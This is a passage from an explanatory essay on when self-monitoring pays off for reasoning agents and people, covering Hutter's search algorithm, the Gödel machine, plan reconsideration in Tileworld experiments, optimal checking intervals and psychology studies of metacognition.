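- With the remaining 80 percent, it runs the program that currently has the lowest limit. It allows 1 step, then starts again with 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching to a better program if one has turned up.

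Let *p* be any program that provably solves the problem, with a provable time limit t<sub>p</sub>(x) for the input *x*. Hutter proves that M takes at most

5 × t<sub>p</sub>(x) + d<sub>p</sub> × (time to calculate t<sub>p</sub>(x)) + c<sub>p</sub>,

where d<sub>p</sub> and c<sub>p</sub> don't depend on the input. M therefore keeps up with the fastest provably good program, apart from a factor of 5 and the other two terms, even if nobody has discovered that program yet.

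Most of the factor of 5 comes from restarting with doubled limits, which accounts for a factor of 4, as it did for Russell and Subramanian's universal program. Studying its own methods leaves M only 80 percent of its time for the runs, so they take 25 percent longer and the total factor becomes 4 / 0.8 = 5.

Hutter's example was matrix multiplication. In 2002, he observed that nobody knew whether a method taking about n² log n steps existed. If one did and it met his conditions, M would match it within a factor of 5 on large enough tables. OpenAI's lower bound now rules out such a method, at least among those built from arithmetic operations. But Hutter's theorem also guaranteed all along that M would use methods taking close to n<sup>9/4</sup> steps, even though nobody knew of such methods until 2026.

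The problem is the size of c<sub>p</sub>, which includes the time M needs to find the proof about *p*. For a proof of *l* bits, Hutter bounds c<sub>p</sub> by 40 × 2<sup>l+1</sup> times a quantity of order l². If the proof takes only 200 bits, about 25 characters of text, and that last quantity is exactly l², then c<sub>p</sub> is about 5 × 10<sup>66</sup> steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup>. The schoolbook method would take as long as c<sub>p</sub> only for tables with more than 10<sup>22</sup> rows. A proof about any real multiplication method would also be far longer than 25 characters.

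At any realistic computing budget, M will find no useful proof. It runs the original program, with all the restarts, and takes up to five times as long as it would without the investigation. This is a performance trade-off, and better scheduling would reduce it without making the search for proofs more useful. M also starts its search afresh for each input. An agent that kept its list of programs between problems could spread c<sub>p</sub> over all of them, but no agent will face the 10<sup>66</sup> problems needed to make this worthwhile.

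Constants this large also occur outside self-study. In October 2026 OpenAI's model found a method for satisfiability, the problem of meeting a list of yes-or-no conditions, whose running time eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the method tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, so it has no advantage on any problem that fits in a computer's memory.

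Hutter's theorem also doesn't cover methods that work well but that nobody can prove correct. If a method's time limit is slow to calculate, the multiplier d<sub>p</sub> can be as damaging as c<sub>p</sub>. Hutter says the theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems.

### A machine that rewrites itself

M can replace its method of solving, but it can't change the 10/10/80 split or how it searches for proofs. Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* can change any part of its software, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its goal and its own initial code. Its description of its own code isn't circular, for much the same reason that Kleene's theorem isn't.

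The searcher looks for a possible rewrite together with a proof that making it now would give higher expected utility than leaving the software alone. Utility here accounts for the time every activity takes, including the proof search, so the machine follows a version of type II rationality. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite.

This rule also stops the machine from accepting the first small improvement it finds. If the machine doesn't rewrite its software now, it keeps searching and may find something better later, so a proof that rewriting now is preferable must account for that possibility. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, relative to the machine's axioms, resources and initial search method.

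The machine should stop studying itself when it can prove that the steps are better spent on its problem. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and a fifth of them will go to the searcher. If it can prove that no useful rewrite will turn up in those 200 steps, it should delete the searcher and use them on the problem. With a billion steps left, a similar proof would be much harder to find, because a rewrite found early could speed up everything that followed. The threshold budget applies here too, but the machine has to prove whether it is above or below the threshold, and that proof also takes steps.

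Schmidhuber's searcher improves on Hutter's by looking for short programs that write proofs, instead of searching through proofs directly. A proof may be 10,000 bits long but so repetitive that a 40-bit program can produce it. Trying all 40-bit programs takes about a trillion attempts, compared with 2<sup>10,000</sup> for all proofs of that length. There may be no program that short for real proofs, though, and every extra bit doubles the number of attempts.

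A more basic limit comes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove, even with unlimited time. With limited time and memory, it must also ignore those whose proofs are too long for it to find. Even if a rewrite had doubled its speed in every trial so far, the machine would reject it unless its axioms let it prove from those trials that the rewrite was worth making. The prover that compares two methods in 50 trials each and picks the winner has no proof that its choice is better, but it can start benefiting after 100 trials.

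### Knowing enough

The Gödel machine can choose between two courses of action without predicting everything it will do. It only has to prove that one is better than the other, which may take much less computation than working out exactly how either will turn out. An agent that accepts good evidence instead of proof can use even less computation, including on problems that have no quick check.

Suppose an agent can check its answers only with a reliable method that takes ten times as much computation as solving the problem. Checking everything would multiply its work by 11. If it checks 1,000 answers chosen at random and finds that 5 percent are wrong, its true error rate is probably between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent. This margin depends on how many answers it checks and hardly at all on how many it produces. The 1,000 checks take as much computation as 10,000 solutions. That is a third of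 the total computation if the agent solves 20,000 problems, about 1 percent if it solves a million, and 0.01 percent if it solves 100 million.

Monitoring of this kind can take as small a share of the budget as one likes, and the share becomes very small at budgets that real machines have. An agent with time for only 100 problems can't build a record this precise, whatever its design, and would have to rely on a few checks and a much rougher estimate. Even a precise record gives only the agent's average reliability on problems like those it sampled. To learn whether a particular answer is among the 5 percent, the agent still has to check that answer.

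## When does it pay to stop and reconsider a plan?

A plan that was right at first can become wrong while an agent is carrying it out, because the world changes. A finished proof stays right or wrong, so an agent can check it whenever it has time. An agent that never reconsiders its plan may keep working towards something that has become impossible, and one that reconsiders after every step may get very little done.

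### Plans as a way of thinking less

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that limited agents need plans partly because plans save thinking. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned his argument into a design for artificial agents. Once a woman has decided to attend a meeting this afternoon, she only has to work out how to get there, and she can ignore any option that would make her miss it. Icard adds that planning lets an agent do some of its thinking early, when it has time to spare.

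Constant rechecking removes this saving. Suppose a plan has 10 steps, and choosing it takes as much time as carrying out 4 of them. An agent that plans once finishes in the time of 14 steps. An agent that replans before every step needs the time of 50, and it reaches the same conclusion each time unless something has changed. Bratman and colleagues conclude that a limited agent should be reluctant to reconsider its plans.

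An agent shouldn't rule out reconsidering its plans, because it made them without knowing everything that would happen. In the 1988 design, a filter discards any option that conflicts with the agent's current plans. A *filter override* runs alongside it and checks for preset signs that a conflicting option deserves attention. If it finds one, the agent deliberates, and may still decide to keep the old plan. Both mechanisms have to use much less computation than deliberation does, or there would be no point in having them.

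Bratman and colleagues call an agent "cautious" when it stops to consider a conflicting option and "bold" when it carries on. Their example is Rosie, a robot that sets out to repair a computer display by replacing the picture tube:

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because this saves a whole tube |
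| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, because the comparison takes more time than it is worth |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | No |
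| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would crowd out important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie installs the worse tube, but Bratman and colleagues don't count this against Rosie's design. Rosie would have lost more by finding out that the other tube was better than it would have gained by installing that tube.

No design gets all six cases right. If an override fired only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could skip the deliberation and switch plans whenever it fired. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, also concludes that a trigger that takes much less computation than deliberation can only be an imperfect guide to what deliberation would decide. Making the override less sensitive reduces wasted deliberation but causes the agent to miss more improvements. The agent could adjust the sensitivity itself,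 lowering it after a run of fruitless deliberation and raising it after too many missed opportunities.

### Bold and cautious agents on a grid

How readily an agent should reconsider its plan is partly an empirical question. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulation built to study it, in which a robot moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes and avoiding obstacles. Holes appear and disappear while the robot is thinking or moving, and the robot earns points for each one it fills.

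Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the task so that the agent only had to reach a hole to fill it. Their bold agent finished each plan before making another, their cautious agent reconsidered at every step, and a third kind reconsidered after a fixed number of steps. They varied how fast the grid changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's *effectiveness*, the share of available points it earned.

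All the agents became less effective as the grid changed faster. Bold agents did better on slowly changing grids, where reconsidering usually confirmed the plan, while cautious agents did better on very fast ones if planning took little time. Kinny and Georgeff also tried bold agents that replanned when particular events occurred, such as when the target hole disappeared or a nearer one appeared. These agents outscored the ones that always finished their plans. They still avoided most of the time spent reconsidering, and they stopped walking towards holes that no longer existed.

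Pollack (1994), in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel, build stockpiles and match tiles to holes by shape. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The most committed agent outscored the least committed at every rate. The difference was largest at intermediate rates and statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest. Pollack's explanation is that an agent in a slow world has time to reconsider and few new options to consider. Commitment becomes more valuable as the world speeds up, because reconsidering takes time the agent can't spare. In a very fast world, the agent completes so few tasks that missing a good one matters more, which offsets part of the benefit of commitment.

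Cautious agents therefore did better than bold ones in Kinny and Georgeff's fastest-changing worlds but never in Pollack's. The time that planning takes probably explains much of the difference. Schut and Wooldridge (2001) varied it in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, making each new plan take 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. When planning took no time, the cautious agent overtook the bold one once the rate of change passed about 28, on a scale that ran up to 80. As planning became slower, the cautious agent's performance fell the most, because it made a new plan before every move.

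Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decided for itself when to replan. It roughly estimated how close a new hole might be by dividing the average distance to any square by the number of holes it expected to have appeared since its last plan. It replanned if its target was farther away than this estimate. For example, if the average distance is 10 squares and the agent expects two new holes, the estimate is 5 squares. The agent then continues towards a target 3 squares away but replans if the target is 8 squares away.

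When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both fixed policies at every rate of change. When planning took a long time, it was only about as effective as the bold agent, though it made far fewer moves, perhaps partly because it spent time planning instead of moving. It also replanned more readily when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen during a longer planning period, which makes it attractive to reconsider sooner. But their rule for the grid leaves out the time a new plan takes, although their general theory includes it. An agent that counted this time would have had a reason to replan less, and might have kept its advantage.

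Cariani objects that the rule ignores much of what matters, including how many points each hole is worth. He also doubts that it counts as metareasoning, since the agent is just running a basic test on its surroundings. The rule is metareasoning in the sense that the agent uses it to decide when to think, but it involves very little self-monitoring. The Tileworld agents track whether changes in the world have made their plans outdated, but the experiments don't test whether an agent can notice that it reasoned badly in the first place.

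Van Zee and Icard (2015), in *Intention Reconsideration as Metareasoning*, modelled an agent on a changing grid that repeatedly chooses between acting on its current policy and stopping to calculate a new one. They compared several strategies for making this choice. Icard later wrote that in such toy environments, even very simple strategies for reconsidering can be optimal. This is encouraging for agents with little computation, though a grid with one kind of goal favours simple rules.

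### How often to check

A simple model shows why the rate of change and the resources used by thinking both matter. Suppose errors arise at an average rate of *r* per second. An error might be a slip in the agent's reasoning or a change in the world that makes its plan wrong. The agent loses *h* points per second from each error until the next check, when it first notices the error. A check uses *m* points and catches any error present.

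If checks are *s* seconds apart, the agent spends m/s points per second on checking. An error is equally likely to arise at any moment between two checks, so it lasts s/2 seconds on average and loses hs/2 points. The total loss per second is

m/s + rhs/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives a best interval of

s* = √(2m/(rh)).

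Take m = 1, r = 0.02 and h = 1, so that errors arise about every 50 seconds and each check costs as much as one second of an unnoticed error:

| Seconds between checks | Lost to checking, per second | Lost to errors, per second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The agent should check every 10 seconds. If it checks every second, it catches errors almost at once but loses five times as much. Never checking would be slightly better than checking every second, provided that further errors do no extra harm while one is already unnoticed, because the loss could then never exceed 1 point per second.

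The formula comes from work on computer failures. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), John Young asked how often a long-running program should save its work. Saving takes time, but a crash destroys all work since the last save, on average half an interval's worth. The mathematics is the same for unnoticed errors as for lost work.

Young's result is an approximation. It assumes that errors are rare enough that two seldom fall between consecutive checks, and that a check takes little time compared with the interval. The approximation is very close in the example. If overlapping errors do no extra harm, an exact calculation gives a best interval of 10.7 seconds and a loss of 0.19.

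The agent doesn't need to know the error rate *r* precisely either. Because the interval depends on the square root of *r*, misjudging *r* by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two, which raises the loss in the table from 0.20 to only 0.25. A rough guess is therefore good enough, so the agent needn't think much about which interval to choose.

The formula also shows how monitoring should change as an agent improves. If errors become a hundred times rarer, the agent should check a tenth as often. If its work also becomes a hundred times more sensitive to errors, the best interval between checks stays at 10 seconds.

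Short tasks may not justify any checks. Unchecked errors lose about rhT²/2 points over a task of *T* seconds, and one check halfway through prevents half of that loss. With the same numbers, the check prevents more than the 1 point lost by making it only if the task lasts more than about 14 seconds.

When checks are less reliable, the agent should check more often. If each check has only a two in three chance of catching an error, independently of the others, the best interval shortens to about 7 seconds and the loss rises to 0.28. Each check is less useful, but an error that one check misses lasts until a later check catches it, so the agent gains more by making the later checks sooner.

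### Timing the next check by the last result

Checking at equal intervals makes sense when errors are equally likely at any moment. Often the agent can use the result of its last check to decide when to check next. In *Monitoring and Control of Anytime Algorithms* (2001), Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein developed a policy for doing this with *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any moment and give the best answer found so far. Under their policy, the agent decides how much metareasoning to do during the run, whereas in earlier models of dividing a budget it decides before solving starts.

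Suppose a program is improving a delivery route and loses 2 points for every 10 seconds of delay. After 10 seconds, the route is worth 8 points half the time and 4 points the other half. Another 10 seconds would raise an 8-point route to 9 points and a 4-point route to 8.

- If the program always stops at 10 seconds, it averages 6 − 2 = 4 points.
- If it always runs for 20 seconds, it averages 8.5 − 4 = 4.5 points.
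- If it checks at 10 seconds, it can stop with a good route for 8 − 2 = 6 points, or continue with a poor one for 8 − 4 = 4. It averages 5 points, minus the cost of the check.

The check is worth making if it uses up less than half a point. If every run improved at the same predictable speed, the check would be worth nothing, because the program could set its stopping time in advance.

Hansen and Zilberstein's method produces a table that specifies, for each combination of elapsed time and current answer quality, how much longer the agent should run the program and whether it should then check again or stop without checking. The method fills in the table by working backwards from the latest time at which the program could stop, subtracting a penalty for each check. It can also allow for a monitor that only estimates the quality of the answer. A designer can build the table beforehand, so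 during the run the agent only has to look up an entry.

### Monitoring on standby

Scheduled checks use computation even when nothing is wrong. An agent could instead wait for a sign of trouble, as Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents did when they replanned because a hole had vanished. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *The Virtual Reality of Homo Economicus* (1995) describes human self-interest in a similar way. On his account, people mostly act from habit and custom, without calculating what is good for them, but they start to calculate when they see signs that a habit is about to seriously harm their interests. Self-interest therefore controls their behaviour even when they aren't thinking about it, because they would reconsider if their habits strayed too far from it.

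Self-monitoring could work the same way. A theorem prover might write without rereading until something unusual happens, such as a proof running to twice its expected length. Bratman's filter override has this structure too, and he argued that people's reconsideration is often unreflective. In the passage Cariani quotes, he says that continuing a plan without thinking about it is rational if it comes from habits of reconsidering that are reasonable to have.

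It is hard to choose what should trigger reconsideration. In the original Tileworld, the agent reconsidered when a new hole was worth more points than its current target by a set margin. The agent could read the points at a glance, but they can be the wrong thing to compare. Suppose an agent needs just 10 more points to reach its goal and is walking towards a distant hole worth 50. If a 10-point hole opens beside it, the agent should turn aside, but this rule won't make it reconsider. Cariani considers comparing how desirable the two options are overall, but estimating that can take as much work as deliberating. He proposes instead that the agent reconsider whenever a conflicting option is good enough in *some* respect that it can assess with almost no computation, such as distance in this example.

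### Errors that raise no alarm

An alarm responds to a mismatch between what the agent expects and what it observes, so it may not go off when the expectations themselves are wrong. Rosie notices the contrast setting and reconsiders, but if the real fault were a loose cable inside the case, Rosie would fit a new tube with no hint that the diagnosis was wrong. Likewise, if a prover misremembers a lemma, its later lines will agree with the misremembered version.

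Slow deterioration can also escape notice. If an alarm fires only when a plan loses 10 percent of its value in a single step, a plan that loses 1 percent at every step will lose almost two fifths of its value over 50 steps without setting it off. Comparing the plan's present value with its starting value would catch this decline. Options that the agent overlooked from the start are harder to catch. In Bratman and colleagues' design, new options come from working out how to carry out existing plans or from perceived changes in the environment, so a better goal that was available all along might never be considered.

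The checking model can show roughly how much these silent errors matter. Suppose the earlier numbers still hold, but an alarm that uses no computation catches 90% of errors as soon as they arise. The other 10% are silent, and only a full check will find them.

An agent that relies on the alarm alone does well until a silent error occurs, which happens about every 500 seconds. It then loses a point per second for the rest of the task. Over 1,000 seconds it loses an average of 0.57 points per second, nearly three times as much as an agent with no alarm that checks every 10 seconds. If it adds a full check every 32 seconds, its loss falls to about 0.06 points per second. The best policy here combines the alarm with scheduled checks, and the agent needs less than a third as many of these checks as it would without an alarm.

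False alarms can cancel this benefit. If the alarm also goes off for no reason every 5 seconds on average, and the agent runs a full check each time, the agent loses about 0.21 points per second. It would do slightly better to switch the alarm off and check every 10 seconds.

An agent on standby also can't tell how many silent errors it is missing, because its records will show none whether there have been none or hundreds. To estimate their rate, it has to make some checks when nothing seems wrong, using a method that doesn't rely on the same beliefs as the work being checked. In the example, 30 checks at 32-second intervals would turn up about two silent errors. That is too few to measure the rate accurately, but the agent needs only a rough estimate to choose a sensible interval.

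## Does self-monitoring cost people performance?

The calculations so far assume that checking uses resources the task could have used. Psychologists can test this in people. If a second task makes someone worse at judging her own answers, self-monitoring probably uses limited resources that other thinking also needs. To find out whether monitoring makes the answers themselves worse, researchers have to vary the amount of monitoring.

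### Telling good monitoring from good performance

In most of these experiments, people make a simple decision hundreds of times and rate their confidence in each answer. They monitor themselves well if they are more confident when they are correct than when they are wrong. This is easier when the task is easy, because clear impressions are then common and almost always correct. A fair measure of monitoring therefore has to account for how well the person does the task.

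Suppose a faint striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and an observer has to say which. Her sensitivity to the pattern is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is how often she answers "right" when the pattern is on the right, F is how often she answers "right" when it is on the left, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. If H is 84 percent and F is 16 percent, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. If she guesses, it is 0.

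*Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2015) measures monitoring with *meta-d′*, the d′ at which an ideal monitor would produce the confidence ratings that the person gave. Suppose people can rate their answers only as "sure" or "unsure". An ideal monitor with a d′ of 2 could be sure of 59 percent of her correct answers and 14 percent of her wrong ones. With a d′ of 1, the figures could be 45 and 22 percent. A person with a d′ of 2 who is sure of 45 percent of her correct answers and 22 percent of her wrong ones therefore has a meta-d′ of 1.

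Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the *M-ratio*, which is 0.5 here and 1 for an ideal monitor. In *Metacognitive Deficiency in a Perceptual but Not a Memory Task*, patients on methadone and a comparison group both answered 71 percent of the visual questions correctly, but the patients were worse at knowing when they were correct. Their average M-ratio was 0.67, compared with 1.01 for the other group.

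The M-ratio rises if d′ falls and meta-d′ stays the same, so a person can appear to monitor herself more efficiently just because she is doing the task worse.

### Does a second task make monitoring worse?

Maniscalco and Lau gave students one or four letters to put in alphabetical order in their heads. While holding the letters in mind, the students judged which of two noisy patches contained stripes and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Having four letters instead of one reduced both d′ and meta-d′ but didn't significantly reduce the M-ratio overall. When the four letters were badly scrambled, though, the M-ratio was about 30 percent lower than with a single letter, and when they were already nearly in order, it didn't fall. Maniscalco and Lau conclude that rearranging the contents of memory, rather than merely storing them, interferes with monitoring.

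It isn't clear how much extra work the scrambled letters required, because they didn't make people slower or less accurate on the memory questions. Some of the estimates also rest on only about 50 decisions per person.

Konishi, Compain and colleagues (2020), in *Resilience of perceptual metacognition in a dual-task paradigm*, got a different result. People watched a cloud of dots and decided whether more of them were red or blue, whether the white ones were moving up or down, or both. They rated their confidence in every decision, so doing both tasks meant monitoring two decisions instead of one. Doing both made people slower and less sensitive to colour, but their M-ratios didn't fall, and the M-ratio for the colour task rose. Part of this rise may come from the drop in colour sensitivity, because the M-ratio divides by d′. But Konishi and colleagues also found no loss with a measure that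 doesn't divide by d′.

The two results are compatible if monitoring depends on a mental process that alphabetising uses but a second visual decision does not. Other experiments also suggest that the kind of second task matters. In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, people judged their own accuracy less well while also working out what someone else was thinking, but control tasks without this element had no detectable effect. *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement* reports no effect of a memory load on monitoring, though participants monitored themselves rather poorly even without the load.

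A heavier load can impair self-monitoring. In *Multitasking costs on metacognition in a triple-task paradigm* (Konishi, Berberian and colleagues, 2021), people followed a moving dot with a mouse, classify symbols that flashed up, and listened for repeated numbers. About every 15 seconds, they estimated how well they had just done. When they did all three tasks at once, their estimates matched their performance less closely on every task. The clearest case is following the dot, because the other tasks made people worse at judging their performance but not at the task itself. They were on target 45 percent of the time with the other tasks and 43 percent without them. These judgements also required people to remember the last several seconds, which may be why they suffered more than confidence in a single decision.

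In *Cognitive Control and Metacognition* (Guzda, Siedlecka and Gruszka, 2026), people identified the colour a word was printed in. On half of the trials, they also had to report the position of a line beside the word. This second task reduced meta-d′, but whether it reduced the M-ratio depended on how the researchers treated trials on which people misreported the line's position.

| Study | People analysed | Added demand | Effect on monitoring |
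|---|---|---|---|
| Maniscalco and Lau | 51 | Alphabetising four scrambled letters instead of holding one | M-ratio fell from 0.71 to 0.49 |
| Konishi and colleagues | 87 | A second decision about the same dots | M-ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.86 for colour; no significant change for motion (0.67 to 0.62) |
| Konishi, Berberian and colleagues | 17 | Two more tasks | Estimates became less accurate for 12 to 14 people, depending on the task |
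| Guzda and colleagues | 66 | A line to report as well as a colour | Meta-d′ fell by 0.33 to 0.69; M-ratio fell in one of two analyses |

All four studies in the table compare each person with themselves, so differences in ability between people can't explain the results. The results suggest that monitoring shares some resources with other thinking, but that people can often do two things at once without losing track of how well they are doing. The studies can't show that monitoring makes anyone perform worse, because the participants monitored themselves in every condition.

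### Does monitoring change the answers?

Psychologists use the term *reactivity* for changes in behaviour that measurement causes. Comparing people who give confidence ratings on a task with people who don't shows whether the extra monitoring helps or hurts their performance.

*Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024) found that students made less accurate decisions when they had to judge their confidence at the same time. Thirty-nine students saw two squares of dots for 160 milliseconds and had to say which contained more. In some blocks they chose between "left" and "right". In others they also had to indicate their confidence, by choosing between "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right". Adding the confidence judgment reduced accuracy from 78 to 75 percent, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

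In another experiment, with 38 students, accuracy fell from 79.2 to 71.3 percent. But when the students chose a side first and rated their confidence immediately after, they were 79.8 percent accurate. The loss also disappeared in a third experiment when the buttons appeared 4.5 seconds after the dots, which gave people time to decide before they thought about confidence. This makes it unlikely that the loss occurred because four buttons were harder to use than two.

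People were less accurate when they monitored a decision while making it, but they could avoid this by giving the same confidence rating a moment later. A shortage of time didn't cause the loss, since there was no deadline and people took longer when they had to do both at once. Double and Birney suggest that judging confidence draws people's attention to other evidence, such as their general ability, which doesn't help them compare dots. People's memory of the dots may also have faded while they thought about how sure they were.

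Confidence ratings can also improve performance. In *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people judged which of two colours covered more of a rectangle. After each decision they either rated their confidence or pressed a number key that the computer had picked, so both conditions needed a similar keystroke. Among 97 healthy people, ratings raised accuracy from 72.0 to 74.9 percent, about half a standard deviation, and slowed decisions by 45 milliseconds. A statistical model of the decisions suggests that people waited for more evidence before answering and also gathered it faster.

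The same ratings slowed 94 patients with depression without significantly improving their accuracy. Yet the two groups had almost identical meta-d′ scores, 1.14 for the patients and 1.12 for the others. The patients could tell their correct answers from their wrong ones about as well as the others could, so the difference probably lies in how people used this information. The difference was modest, though, and needs replication.

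Zhang and colleagues gave everyone separate time to rate their confidence, so the gain in healthy people doesn't show that rating would be worthwhile if total time were fixed. If a person had to fit her decisions and ratings into the same few minutes, the value of rating would depend on how much mistakes matter, as it does for the theorem prover. If we ignore the pauses between pictures, rating would increase her number of correct answers only if each rating took less than about 6 milliseconds, far less than anyone needs to press a key. But if a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, each rating could take up to about 0.65 seconds and still improve her score.

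### When the rating measures something else

Results on reasoning tests are more mixed. *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children's Academic Assessment Performance?* describes an experiment in which Double and Birney gave two groups 20 minutes to solve 20 problems from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common test in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. People who rated their confidence after each problem solved more of them than people who didn't, so monitoring seems to have helped even within a fixed time. But in the paper's own three-year school study, confidence ratings made no difference to children's test results.

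*Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes another experiment, in which giving ratings helped older adults who were already confident in their reasoning and harmed those who were not, even after allowing for differences in reasoning ability. Industry managers performed worse in a study that asked for ratings than in one that did not.

The explanation may have little to do with monitoring. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019), one group rated how confident they were that two squares had the same colour, which was irrelevant to the problems. Their performance changed too, although the rating didn't require them to examine their reasoning. When the researchers removed the word "confident" from ordinary ratings, the effect disappeared. The word may have reminded people of how good or bad they believed they were at such problems.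 If so, unconfident people did worse because of their beliefs about themselves, and the result doesn't show that monitoring used up thought they needed for the test.

Other ways of prompting self-monitoring do less harm to performance. Double and Birney cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which people thought aloud as they worked. Saying what they were thinking had no overall effect on performance, while explaining their thinking improved it. Another meta-analysis found that asking people how likely they were to remember pairs of words slightly improved their memory for related pairs, such as "doctor" and "nurse", but not for unrelated ones. This may be because judging a related pair draws attention to the connection between the words, which helps people remember them later. So prompts to self-monitor can improve performance by making people process the material more thoroughly, and experiments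 rarely separate this effect from the benefit of people knowing how well they are doing.

### When attention disrupts a skill

Paying attention to oneself can also hurt performance when there is no shortage of mental resources. Beginners at golf think about their grip, stance and swing one step at a time. With practice, these steps become a routine that needs little attention. According to *Choking under pressure*, the *explicit monitoring theory* holds that pressure makes skilled people attend to each step again and try to control it, which disrupts the routine. A rival explanation is that pressure distracts people. *Performance under pressure in skill tasks* describes worry as a second task that takes up working memory, and notes that both explanations may be partly right.

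Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr tested these ideas in *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001). They first found that expert golfers remembered less about individual putts than novices did, a sign that experts putt without attending to each step. They then trained people either to putt or to do "alphabet arithmetic", such as checking whether B + 3 = E, and put them under pressure to do well. Pressure harmed the putting but not the arithmetic. Practising putting with a distracting second task did not prevent the harm, but practising in front of a camera, which made people self-conscious from the start, did. The results favour explicit monitoring over distraction as the explanation, at least for putting.

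A later experiment by Beilock, Carr and colleagues separated the two kinds of loss more directly. Experienced golfers putted more accurately while listening for a particular tone than while attending to their swing and saying "stop" at the end of it. Both tasks took up attention, so the golfers seem to have had some to spare, and did worse because they directed it at their swing. The difference is unlikely to arise just because watching one's swing is more demanding than listening for a tone. That should have hurt beginners most, but in a similar experiment on dribbling a football, novices did better when they attended to their feet.

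The distinction matters because the remedies differ. When monitoring hurts performance because resources are scarce, more attention or a less demanding check can solve the problem. Extra attention doesn't help a golfer whose swing gets worse because she is watching it. She can watch something else, such as where the ball stops, or think about her technique between putts. The theory attributes the harm to step-by-step control as well as attention, so some of it may come from interfering with the swing rather than observing it.

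Newer putting studies give this picture only partial support. The review *Motor learning in golf* covers five putting experiments that compared attention to the body with attention to the outcome or with other kinds of focus. Three found an advantage for attending to the outcome, one had mixed results, and one found little difference. *Comparison of internal vs. external vs. holistic attentional focus in golf putting* (2026) tested 24 novice or beginner children. They putted worst when given no instructions about attention, and did better even when told to focus on their own movements. This fits the idea that self-monitoring disrupts a skill only once it has become automatic, though any instruction might also have made the children try harder.

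The alphabet arithmetic result may be more relevant to problem solving, because a person who works through a problem consciously has no automatic routine for monitoring to disrupt. But experts do much of their reasoning by quick recognition, as when a chess master sees a good move at a glance, and these experiments don't show whether monitoring that process would harm it.

Conway-Smith (2026) proposes in *Metacognitive Skill Learning* that with practice, people turn deliberate monitoring into fast, automatic routines, much as golfers do with a swing. If this is right, experiments that ask people to monitor themselves in an unfamiliar way overstate how much monitoring reduces performance in someone who has done it for years.

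### Why people who monitor well often perform well

People who are better at monitoring and regulating their own thinking, or metacognition, tend to be slightly more intelligent and do slightly better academically. Ohtani and Hisasaka found these weak positive correlations in a 2018 meta-analysis of 149 samples from 118 articles. Metacognition still predicted academic performance when they controlled for intelligence. The strength of the correlations depended on how researchers measured metacognition. Some use questionnaires about people's habits, while others test how people actually monitor and regulate their thinking, as *Performance-based metacognitive tests versus self-report* explains.

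These correlations don't rule out a trade-off, because people who can do more mental work may both check more and score higher, like the theorem provers with 200 steps. Suppose Ana can do 60 units of mental work during an exam and Ben can do 30. Each unit of solving earns 2 points, and each unit of checking earns 1 by catching mistakes, so either of them loses a point for every unit moved from solving to checking.

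| | Budget | Units of checking | Units of solving | Score | Score without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 120 |
| Ben | 30 | 5 | 25 | 55 | 60 |

Ana checks four times as much as Ben and scores almost twice as high, so checking and success go together. Yet both would score higher if they checked less. Ana does better than Ben because she has twice his budget, and her lead would be even larger if neither checked.

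There is some evidence that budgets differ in this way. In *Effects of Working Memory Capacity on Metacognitive Monitoring*, people with larger working memories were better at telling which words they had recalled correctly. A large working memory also helps with many other tasks, so it could make the same people good at both monitoring themselves and solving problems.

Controlling for intelligence removes only part of the problem, because people with the same intelligence test score can still differ in how much time, energy or schooling they bring to an exam. Intelligence tests may also reward checking. If checking helps people avoid mistakes on the test, controlling for their scores removes some of the benefit researchers want to measure.

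The opposite mistake is also possible. If weak students check a lot because they make many mistakes, while strong students rarely check, more checking would go with lower scores even if checking raised every student's score.

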